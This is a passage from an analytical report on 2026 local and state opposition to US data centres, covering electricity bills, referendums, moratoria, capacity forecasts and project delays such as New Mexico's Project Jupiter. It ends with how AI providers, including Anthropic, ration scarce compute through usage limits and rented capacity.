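If the utility has spare capacity and the data centre pays the same rate as everyone else, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost over all customers, it rises to 10.8 cents. If the data centre pays the $150 million itself, the fixed cost for everyone else still falls to 8.3 cents. The effect on bills depends on how much spare capacity the region has and who pays for upgrades.

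North Dakota is an example of the favourable case. A 180 MW data centre opened in 2022 near Ellendale, where there was surplus power, and state regulators approved a special rate for it. The utility, Montana-Dakota Utilities, told legislators that the arrangement returned $10 million a year to its other customers, according to Prairie Public's *MDU representative talks data centers and power demands* (2024). The figure is the company's own, but the explanation is plausible. The utility also serves Mandan, so some people voting on the 25 MW cap may already have lower bills because of the Ellendale data centre.

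Evidence from the PJM region suggests the opposite. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that PJM states approved in 2024 solely to connect data centres, at a cost of about $4.3 billion. Utilities put more than 95% of this into general charges that all retail customers pay, NationofChange reports. Virginia accounted for $1.9 billion and Ohio for $1.3 billion. The study shows who is paying for the projects, but not how much bills have risen, since data centres also pay the general charges and utilities recover such costs over many years.

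The shortage of power plants probably costs PJM's customers more than the wires do. The market monitor estimates $29.4 billion in extra capacity costs over four auctions, or about $7.4 billion a year. Divided equally among the region's roughly 67 million people, that would be $110 per person per year, although businesses pay a large part of it. The wires would cost $64 per person even if customers paid for all of them in a single year.

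Ohio is in the PJM grid, so its voters had more reason than most to complain about electricity bills. But a local ban does little to lower those bills, because PJM spreads capacity costs across a wide area. A household in Trenton pays much the same whether the next data centre is built there or in Virginia.

In Arkansas, the utility Entergy added charges to bills to pay for a solar site that will serve a Google data centre and for two other plants. Next year, legislators from both chambers may revisit the 2025 law behind the charges. On 2 December, a Republican senator filed a bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of their power, Arkansas Advocate reports.

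People's own bills are weak evidence that data centres raise prices. A resident of Oneonta, New York, blamed data centres for a monthly bill that rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026, but this compares a mild month with a hot one and ignores other reasons that prices rise.

Energy bills also explain less of the opposition than politicians tend to assume. In the Gallup survey, 73% of people who worried about the cost and availability of energy opposed a local data centre, but so did 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much wider for the environment: 78% of people who worried about it were opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. When researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and only 10% mentioned utility costs, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats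 Win the Midterms* (2026).

### Water, noise, air and jobs

Water use depends on how a data centre cools its servers, so complaints about it may be justified in some towns but not others. The plan for Ashville called for 50,000 gallons a day, about as much as 170 typical American households use. That is noticeable in a village of 4,500 people but small compared with a river's flow. One Kansas measure bans sites that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A limit like this addresses the complaint directly, while a 25 MW cap also excludes large sites that use little water.

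Noise and air pollution are more serious where a data centre has its own power plant. The developer in Ashville, EdgeConneX, planned an 800 MW gas plant beside its two data centre buildings. Such plants can protect other customers from higher bills, but they expose neighbours to exhaust and turbine noise. A town can therefore have good reason to reject a project that is better for the region's electricity customers.

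The complaint about jobs is largely correct. Supporters of the Clarksville project expect more than 200 permanent jobs, or about one for every $33 million invested. The Ellendale site created 20 to 30. Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years.

Tax revenue is a better argument for a data centre, at least where officials haven't waived most of it. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, cites Georgia's estimate that it lost $2.5 billion to data centre tax breaks in one year. The true loss is smaller if some of those data centres would have gone to another state without the tax break. Clarksville keeps 35% of the normal property tax, which could still be a lot of money for a small city.

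### Distrust of AI companies

Researchers disagree about how far objections to data centres are objections to AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a survey experiment that compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but seemed to use their answers about data centres to judge the whole AI industry. A November 2025 survey, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, led its designer to the opposite conclusion, that people judge data centres like any other big industrial project. In that survey, the expected effect on quality of life mattered more than power prices.

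Both findings may have been right at the time, because data centres became much more closely associated with AI during 2026. But general distrust of AI can't by itself explain the rise in opposition, since the Annenberg survey found that views of AI had barely changed. Distrust may instead make people less willing to put up with noise or higher bills for the industry's benefit.

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gives some support to this. Opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the question included AI safety rules (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). A town council can't offer such rules, though, and people often agree to a hypothetical safeguard more readily than to a real building.

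Developers and officials have also created distrust by moving fast. Construction in Harwood began less than a month after residents learned of the project. Ashville's council passed its agreement with EdgeConneX as an emergency measure, and the village then refused to forward residents' petition for a referendum. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village to forward it because the council hadn't explained why the project couldn't wait 30 days, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026).

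### What developers offer in return

The Ashville vote tested whether a large payment could win public consent. In March, EdgeConneX proposed up to $102 million for the village, the township and the school district. Scioto Post's *Ashville Council Holds First Reading on Emergency Data Center Resolution* (2026) lists $64 million for crowded schools, up to $3 million for the fire department and up to $35 million for water, sewers and roads. Officials had warned that without outside funding, upgrades to the old waterworks could add about $100 a month to residents' water bills. In November, 82% voted against the agreement.

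The offer was generous by one measure. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Ashville's package came to more than $22,000 per villager, though the schools also serve children from outside the village and nobody would have received a cheque.

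Direct payments might work better. If the survey answers are reliable, a $10,000 rebate for everyone would raise support from less than a fifth to nearly three-fifths. The institute estimates that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a 100 MW site loses that much in a little over five months of delay, so the developer of a large campus could afford it. But people may vote differently from how they answered the survey once a company has offered them money.

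Clarksville is the best evidence that a bargain can change a vote. Serverfarm gave $150,000 to the school district and opened a local office, and Debra Hobbs, who helped force the referendum, thinks this spending helped win people over. The sum was far less than Ashville's $102 million. It may have mattered more that the data centres in Clarksville and Harwood were already under construction. Voters in both towns had little chance of stopping the project but could keep some of the benefits by siding with the developer, while voters in Ashville could still hope to stop theirs.

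Voters do support bargains they can enforce. Perry's bond requirement won 87%, more than any of Ohio's bans. The industry has offered a looser bargain, a "Good Actor Pledge" in which companies promise to pay for their own power, limit water use and invest locally. The trade group Infrastructure for America published it after the November votes, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), so it can't have affected them.

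Congress is considering the Ratepayer Protection Act, a national promise on electricity bills. It cleared a House committee 52 to 0 in July 2026, a sign that neither party wants to defend charging households for data centres. The bill will lapse in January if it hasn't become law by then. There is no evidence that it changed any local vote, and Heatmap found more opposition in August than in May.

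### Ohio's proposed constitutional ban

Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, wants to amend the state constitution to ban the construction of data centres larger than 25 MW. Legislators couldn't override the ban with an ordinary law, the way West Virginia's legislators overrode local limits. Only another statewide vote could repeal it.

The group first aimed for the November 2026 ballot, which required about 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of the state's counties by 1 July (Ohio State University Farm Office, 2026). It fell well short and is now aiming for 2027. Austin Baurichter, one of its organisers, estimates that it has about 150,000 signatures (WVXU, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

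High turnout in November will probably raise the number of signatures required above 459,000, because the requirement is 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor. Volunteers have collected roughly 20,000 signatures a month since April. If the deadline again falls around the start of July, they will need to collect more than 40,000 a month, plus extra to replace any that officials reject. That probably requires paid collectors or a much larger organisation, though campaigners now have local groups in the towns that voted this year.

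Governor-elect Amy Acton could weaken the case for the amendment by acting first. She campaigned on a conditional moratorium, but Baurichter dismisses this as "political doublespeak" and says the group would accept nothing less than a full 12-month pause. If the amendment reaches the ballot, the result will be a better test of public opinion than any of the local votes, because the whole state will vote rather than a town that campaigners chose.

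## How much capacity has been stopped, and how builders get around the limits

Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres across the United States, publishes the best-known estimates of the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. It estimated the total at $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. Its *Q1 2026* report gives a quarterly record of about $130 billion, across at least 75 projects. In the second quarter of 2026, the total fell to $68 billion across 45 projects.

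### What the counts include

10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, runs the tracker, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). The firm charges $2,500 for the full report on the second quarter of 2025, so few outsiders can check the list of projects behind the total.

The totals add blocked projects to delayed ones. If a council rejects one $10 billion data centre and another opens six months late, each adds $10 billion to the total. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year of delay costs 5.5% of a site's value, so the six-month delay would cost only about $275 million. A project that officials delay in one quarter and reject in the next could also appear in both quarters' totals.

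The dollar figures are also a problem because they count what developers announced, not what anyone had spent or borrowed. Industrial Info Resources put actual capital investment in US data centres at $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. That is three months of spending, while the $68 billion is the entire planned budget of 45 projects, some of which might never have found a tenant. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that opponents stopped more than builders built that quarter. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, $68 billion would buy about 1.5 GW and $130 billion about 3 GW.

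Heatmap's data service, which counts only cancellations, found that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). That is enough to build about 6 GW of capacity. Heatmap considers the figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, but some of these projects may have failed mainly for lack of power or customers. The rise in cancellations suggests that opposition wasn't fading, despite the fall in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count.

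### What builders are still building

Construction has sped up despite the opposition. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 new moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, expects the world to add more than 50 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, about as much as the industry had built up to 2024. Nearly half of this, over 24 GW, is at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

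SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW of capacity in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure. In an audit described in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the firm compared more than 400 local restrictions with the records of thousands of projects. The restrictions covered about 20 GW of planned capacity but were likely to delay only 1.5 GW. New York's order delayed another 0.8 GW, bringing the total to 2.3 GW, or about 6% of the additions expected in 2027.

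A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site, applies to an approval the developer still lacks, and lasts beyond the date the developer needs that approval. Even then, it adds no delay if the project is waiting longer for something else, such as electrical equipment. Michigan had 45 moratoria but almost no planned capacity exposed to them. A Google campus there is on industrial land already zoned for data processing. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for its special exception, and local approval slipped to 2027.

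SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than other forecasters. Its forecasts imply about 100 GW of US additions in 2027 and 2028, while Rystad Energy expects about 72 GW. The 28 GW difference is about twelve times the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis found delayed, so the effect of moratoria is still small compared with ordinary uncertainty about construction. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for those two years past its planned year.

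In February, the research firm Sightline Climate gave a gloomier forecast, estimating that 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 would be late or never open (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline probably tracked mostly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed and many of which have inexperienced developers. The same objection applies to counts of cancellations, because a $20 billion announcement from a newcomer attracts more protest and press than an extension to an existing campus.

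### How to work out the net loss

A refusal costs less compute than its headline size if the developer builds somewhere else. Suppose officials refuse *C* gigawatts, and developers rebuild *R* of them at other sites, *d* years late. Over the first *T* years after the original opening dates, the loss is

(*C* − *R*) × *T* + *R* × *d*

in gigawatt-years, where one gigawatt-year is a gigawatt of capacity running for a year. The first term is the capacity nobody replaces, and the second is the time lost in moving the rest.

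In the table, *C* is 6 GW and *T* is five years. The 6 GW is roughly what the $260 billion in cancellations reported by Heatmap would have bought. The amounts rebuilt and the delays are assumptions.

| Assumed case | Rebuilt elsewhere | Delay | Never replaced (GW-years) | Lost in moving (GW-years) | Total loss (GW-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites are easy to find | 5.4 GW | 1 year | 3 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
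| Middle case | 4 GW | 1.5 years | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sites are running out | 2 GW | 2 years | 20 | 4 | 24 |

If developers moved none of the 6 GW elsewhere, they would lose 30 gigawatt-years. Even when they replace 90% of the 6 GW, they lose more than a quarter of those gigawatt-years.

These loss estimates are too high if some of the refused projects would have failed anyway. Developers have announced 300 GW of US capacity for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects them to build 121 GW, or 40%. If the refused projects had the same 40% chance of being built, the middle case falls to 6.4 gigawatt-years, an average of about 1.3 GW over the five years. Rystad expects the country to have about 177 GW installed at the end of 2029, so the average loss would be less than 1% of that.

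The formula also treats each project separately. A developer that moves may take turbines or a grid connection that another developer would have used, in which case the country gains nothing from the move. But a refusal doesn't reduce compute when chips are the tightest limit, and Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could replace data centres and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant worries instead that AI companies will have more chips than working buildings to put them in, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

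Rystad's forecast for Texas assumes that builders eventually complete every delayed project. If Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa pauses permits until new rules take effect in September 2027, about 3 GW would open late. If state agencies then took six to eight months to issue approvals instead of two, about 7 GW would be late. If the pauses lasted another year, more than 10 GW would be late, and the United States would end 2029 with about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Most of the difference would disappear by the end of 2030.

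### Why a refusal takes years to show

Refusing a permit in 2026 has little effect on the supply of compute in 2026 or 2027. The Carnegie Endowment puts the time from approval to running chips at 24 months, so a site refused in December 2026 would have opened around the end of 2028. Most of the data centres due to open before then already have their permits.

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in SemiAnalysis's top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. Builders haven't started most of the 62.2 GW the firm expects nationwide in 2028, and Texas accounts for nearly 30% of that. Rystad estimates that roughly 19 GW, or 16% of the capacity it expects by 2030, still needs approval.

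So the audit would have found few delays even if the moratoria of 2026 later cause serious ones. It also couldn't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Archie Hall, a reporter for The Economist who visited Michigan and Ohio, thinks this deterrence is the bigger risk, although he guesses that it affects where data centres get built more than whether they get built.

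State restrictions have also widened since the summer. Oregon extended its pause from state land to air and water-discharge permits on 9 October. After the November elections, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause, with 158.6 GW of planned capacity between them, 41% of the national total. Much of that capacity is speculative and the pauses may be short, but local restrictions covered only 20 GW in September.

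Delays become much more expensive as a project advances. *Election Aftershocks* (2026), from the newsletter On Energy by an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, estimates that a year's delay costs under $1 million per megawatt before construction and $8.4 million to $14.7 million once the chips have arrived. The Carnegie figure of $5.5 million falls between the two. Developers will therefore spend heavily to rescue a finished site, though they can abandon an unbuilt one cheaply.

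This gives developers a reason to keep several sites in reserve, and they already hold land for an estimated 272 GW. A company that wants two campuses may propose five and drop the three that meet the most resistance. Opponents would have stopped three projects, and a tracker could add large sums to its total for them, but the company would still have built both campuses it wanted.

### On-site power

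A developer can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity at the data centre, usually from natural gas. SemiAnalysis tracks firm orders for 75 GW of on-site gas generation, about twice the US data centre capacity it expects builders to add in 2027.

AI companies can afford to pay a lot for this power. If it cost twice as much as the grid electricity in Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site would pay an extra $590 million a year. A one-year delay, at the Carnegie rate, would cost as much as about nine years of that extra expense. Utilities are also making grid power less attractive. Of the ten tariffs for large users that Enverus compared, eight charge customers for at least 70% of their contracted power for 10 to 20 years, even if they use less.

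A site with its own gas plant needs an air permit, usually a pipeline, and turbines or other generating equipment, which are in short supply. SpaceX has 89 turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW for its Colossus 2 data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Emissions rules will eventually limit the turbines to about 1.24 GW. An agreement with Mississippi lets SpaceX run the extra turbines temporarily, but it has promised to phase them out by July 2027. Generating its own power has gained SpaceX time, but it will then need about 1.2 GW from the grid, roughly half its supply. It would still be some 300 MW short, which batteries would have to cover.

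In Texas, about half of planned capacity would generate at least some of its own power. The state's September pause on permits, including air permits, also covered these sites, even those with no grid connection. Rystad expects the new pause Hinojosa has promised to catch most of them again, because it would start only about two months after the end of the old one, and an air permit takes longer than that.

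### Moving within the United States

Moving a project costs least before construction, but the land alone can be expensive. Amazon bought a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, for $427 million in 2026, roughly four times its assessed value, because the zoning appeared to allow data centres. It planned four buildings totalling more than 800,000 square feet. After residents objected, it agreed never to build data centres there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). It will also give the county land and cash worth about $70 million and use most of the site for housing and other development. If the campus is worth only its assessed value without data centres, Amazon overpaid by about $320 million.

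For a company that invests on Amazon's scale, the lost time probably matters more. A new site needs its own permits and, unless it already has power, a new place in the grid queue. In PJM's region, the study results alone could take until the end of 2028. Virginia will also require large power users that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million per megawatt as collateral, which could come to $750 million for a 500 MW campus.

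The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, does not apply to SpaceX's planned data centre because the city removed the land from the city limits. Goreham suggests in *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It's Not Stopping Construction* that other developers can look for closed factories and coal plants. An old coal plant may already have heavy power lines and neighbours who are used to industry, but the number of such sites is limited, and they may still need new permits.

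A company can train AI models hundreds of miles from its customers, so training is easier to relocate than services that must respond almost instantly. The large training campuses that local size limits rule out are therefore among the easiest projects to move.

### Building abroad

US moratoria don't apply to foreign sites, but those sites usually take longer to build and can face local opposition too. At the Carnegie rate, the extra 18 months a major project takes in Germany would cost a 100 MW site about $825 million, not counting differences in power or labour prices. Google also had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, so builders who move to another rich democracy may face similar opponents there.

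Other countries also have less construction under way to absorb projects that leave the US. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that the rest of the world will add about 12 GW in 2027, less than a third of the US figure, if both forecasts measure capacity the same way. If 10 GW of American projects moved abroad, foreign builders would need nearly twice as many sites, workers and power connections as they expect to use that year. US export controls also keep the best chips out of some countries.

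### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus at Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico, where Oracle plans to supply OpenAI with computing power from 2028. In September 2025, county commissioners voted on $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds, which reduce the project's taxes without putting the county in debt. In WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*, a state legislator recalls that the backers threatened to go elsewhere when residents asked for at least a month's delay.

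Project Jupiter's developers planned two gas plants on the site and a 17-mile pipeline to supply them, so they needed a state air permit and a route for the pipeline (Western Water, 2026, *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits*). New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state land in March 2026 and again in July (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She cited environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would receive (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). By August, the pipeline was delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

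The pipeline also needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

After receiving more than 7,000 public comments, New Mexico moved its decision on Project Jupiter's air permit from April to July to make time for a hearing. Meanwhile, the developers replaced the planned turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle (2026) said the change would lower emissions and save water. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings, and the official in charge of the hearing stepped down after environmental groups sought his disqualification. The court lifted its pause on 17 September, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project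 Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

Oracle revised the fuel cell plan again in October, to cut emissions by about 35%. The state's lawyers responded that the application was "not ready for primetime". On 3 November, state officials and the developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing planned for 7 December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The buildings still had no power, and officials couldn't say how long their review would take.

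Earlier in the year, Oracle accused opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging", News From The States reports, but the latest delay followed from Oracle's own redesign. Opponents have also raised technical doubts that the state would have to examine anyway. The emissions estimates multiply the test results from one 65-kilowatt fuel cell by 37,800, so a small measurement error could become a large one. The manufacturer, Bloom Energy, depends on China for scandium, a metal in the cells. The plan also includes 2,462 MW of fuel cells to supply 1,600 MW. Critics question why the site needs 862 MW of spare capacity, though without the grid it probably needs some for breakdowns.

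In late September Oracle sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a party's control. According to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*, Oracle wants to defer payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening, but doesn't want to leave the project. If the notice is valid, the developer would bear more of the cost of any delay.

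At the Carnegie rate, each year of delay to a 1,600 MW campus would cost about $8.8 billion. Moving could easily cost more. If a replacement site opened three years late because it needed land, permits and new buildings, Oracle would lose 4.8 gigawatt-years of computing, as much as it would lose by waiting three years in New Mexico. Oracle therefore has good reason to stay unless it expects the permit to take more than three years, and its earlier threat to leave is much less believable now that the buildings are up.

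So far, the delays haven't reduced the supply of compute, because the campus isn't due to open for more than a year. That could change soon. Governor-elect Deb Haaland will choose who runs the agency that decides on the air permit, and legislators are drafting a moratorium on new large data centres that may last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). An 18-month wait from January would push the permit to mid-2028, and the campus would probably miss its opening date. When four legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", but its supporters now include Nathan Small, a senior legislator who backed Jupiter early on.

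Jupiter also shows why announced project values are unreliable. At Epoch AI's typical cost, a site with 1,600 MW of power would cost at most about $70 billion to build, less than half the announced $165 billion. Data Center Watch can't have counted the project at its announced value in either of the first two quarters of 2026, because that value exceeds its total for each quarter. Counting it that way in a later quarter could more than double that quarter's total, even though nobody has cancelled the campus.

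### Whether demand only moves

The chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, says that opposition only moves demand for data centres elsewhere. SemiAnalysis's national forecast supports him so far, since it barely changed over twelve months in which local governments adopted hundreds of moratoria. Clarksville, Arkansas, voted for its data centre in December, and developers are considering many more sites than they need. The National's *Rage against the machines* (2026) cites Cleanview's count of at least 64 cancelled projects, compared with about 2,800 in development.

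Others think acceptable sites are running out. Loudoun County earned about $1.2 billion in property tax from data centres in its last financial year, 39% of its budget, and it still negotiated Amazon's withdrawal. Freedom Bunker asks who will say yes if a county with so much to gain says no. But Loudoun already has about 233 data centre buildings, so it has less to gain from another than a poor county with none, and more residents who are tired of them. Amazon was willing to pay four times the assessed value, which is stronger evidence of scarcity because it suggests that suitably zoned land was already hard to find.

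CoreWeave's chief executive is probably right about the capacity due in 2027, most of which is already under construction. From 2028, the outcome depends more on state governments. A developer can avoid a county's ban by building in the next county, but avoiding permit pauses in several large states at once is much harder, especially for a campus that also needs gigawatts of power. Most of the winning Democratic candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. If they settle for that, most of the refused capacity will open late or somewhere else. More of it will never open if they extend their pauses every year.

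## How AI companies ration capacity among customers and their own researchers

Permit refusals in 2026 will mostly affect data centres due in 2028 or later, but AI companies were already short of compute early in 2026. They had to decide which customers to limit and how much capacity to keep for their own research.

### How usage limits work

The provider's software checks the account's allowance before running a customer's request. It then deducts an amount that depends on the length of the task and the size of the model. Once the allowance runs out, the customer has to wait for it to reset, pay more or use a smaller model.

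Limits matter most on flat-rate plans. Heim told Scientific American that a heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light one, but a customer who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If a typical customer on a $20 plan uses $8 of compute a month, one who uses ten times as much costs the provider $80, and the $60 loss wipes out the profit from five typical customers. Customers who pay for each token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) cover their own costs, but providers still cap how fast these customers can send requests.

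| Tool | How it works | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session limit | An allowance that resets every few hours | Occasional users | People who work in long bursts |
| Weekly cap | A ceiling on total use over a week | Light users | People who run AI agents day and night |
| Peak-hour rule | The same task uses up more of the allowance at busy times | Night workers and distant time zones | People who work office hours |
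| Paid priority | A higher fee buys a larger allowance or faster service | Customers with money | Free users and those on cheap plans |
| Reserved capacity | The customer pays for a fixed amount whether or not it uses it | Large firms with steady demand | Start-ups that can't predict their needs |
| Waiting list or closed sign-ups | New customers have to wait | Existing customers | Newcomers |
| Cheaper default model | Requests go to a smaller model unless the user chooses otherwise | People with simple questions | People who don't know they can switch |

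A peak-hour rule can help even if the total allowance stays the same. Suppose a provider can handle 100 units of work an hour, and customers want 130 an hour during six busy hours and 70 an hour during the other 18. The provider's daily capacity of 2,400 units exceeds the daily demand of 2,040, but it has to turn away 180 units during the busy hours. If customers spread those 180 units evenly over the quieter hours, demand in those hours rises to 80 an hour and the provider can meet all of it.

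Reserved capacity also protects the provider. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts favour companies large enough to commit years ahead.

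### Anthropic's limits in 2026

In late March 2026, Anthropic announced that people on its free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Weekly limits stayed the same. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said about 7% of users would hit session limits they wouldn't have hit before, and suggested moving heavy background jobs to quieter hours, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had temporarily doubled the allowance outside those hours.

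The 7% probably accounted for much more than 7% of the computing, since heavy users are the most likely to hit a limit. Some of them complained of using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. The effect also depended on where users lived. The busy period covered most of the working day in New York (8 a.m. to 2 p.m.) but fell in the evening in India (5.30 to 11.30 p.m.).

Anthropic also saved compute in less visible ways. It lowered a default setting for its model's thinking and later stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. In *The Pulse*, Gergely asks whether Anthropic was also rationing when it banned corporate accounts and removed Claude Code, its programming tool, from some $20 plans. That is less certain, since he also describes the removal as a growth experiment.

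Outages ration capacity without any plan. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand, and Tech Brew (2026) found that frequent downtime was pushing some business customers to competitors. A provider can use usage limits to protect the customers it most wants to keep, but an outage can stop work for hospitals and hobbyists alike.

In May, about six weeks after the peak-hour announcement, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes it as having more than 300 MW of capacity and 220,000 Nvidia chips, all available within a month. The company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans and ended the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max. It also raised Opus limits for customers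 who pay by the token. The announcement doesn't mention weekly caps, so customers who were hitting them may have gained little.

Nobody had to build anything to ease this shortage. The chips were already running, but they belonged to a competitor that could spare them.

### Closed sign-ups and a closed product

In April, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the blunter step of pausing new sign-ups for its coding assistant, Copilot, according to LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026). Like the suppliers that put established customers on quotas and turn new ones away, GitHub protected people who already relied on its product. The freeze shut out new customers even if they would have been willing to pay much more than existing ones.

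OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week. Scientific American presents this as another sign of the compute shortage, though a company might also close a product that doesn't earn enough. Either way, OpenAI could now use Sora's chips for coding, and Sora's users lost out to customers whose work was worth more to the company.

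### Renting from competitors

Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that also sell AI models. A cloud company with a new data centre can use it for its own AI products, rent it to a developer such as Anthropic for years, or rent it in small pieces at short notice. The first option may improve its models, while the second guarantees income but helps a rival.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It added that they could also learn about its business from its orders. Companies list every plausible risk in such documents, so the warning alone doesn't prove that anyone held back capacity. RTTNews (2026) relays reports, based on a leaked version of the prospectus, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity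 from all three because they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

The contracts in the filing suggest that the three companies were still willing to sell a great deal. These are the largest, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave | Sells rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default | No |
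| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Yes |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver | Yes |
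| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets | No |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a building in time | No |

The four rivals account for about $390 billion of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would lose money if it ran out of compute. Their conflict of interest probably affects when they sell and at what price more than whether they sell. Anthropic needed chips in the spring of 2026, but much of what it had ordered was not due until 2027 or later.

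Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from $518 billion to about $895 billion. The lower figures come from earlier documents or leave out some equipment leases. The highest, which is mostly for computing and infrastructure, comes from a 2 November filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, a little over 1% of the highest total.

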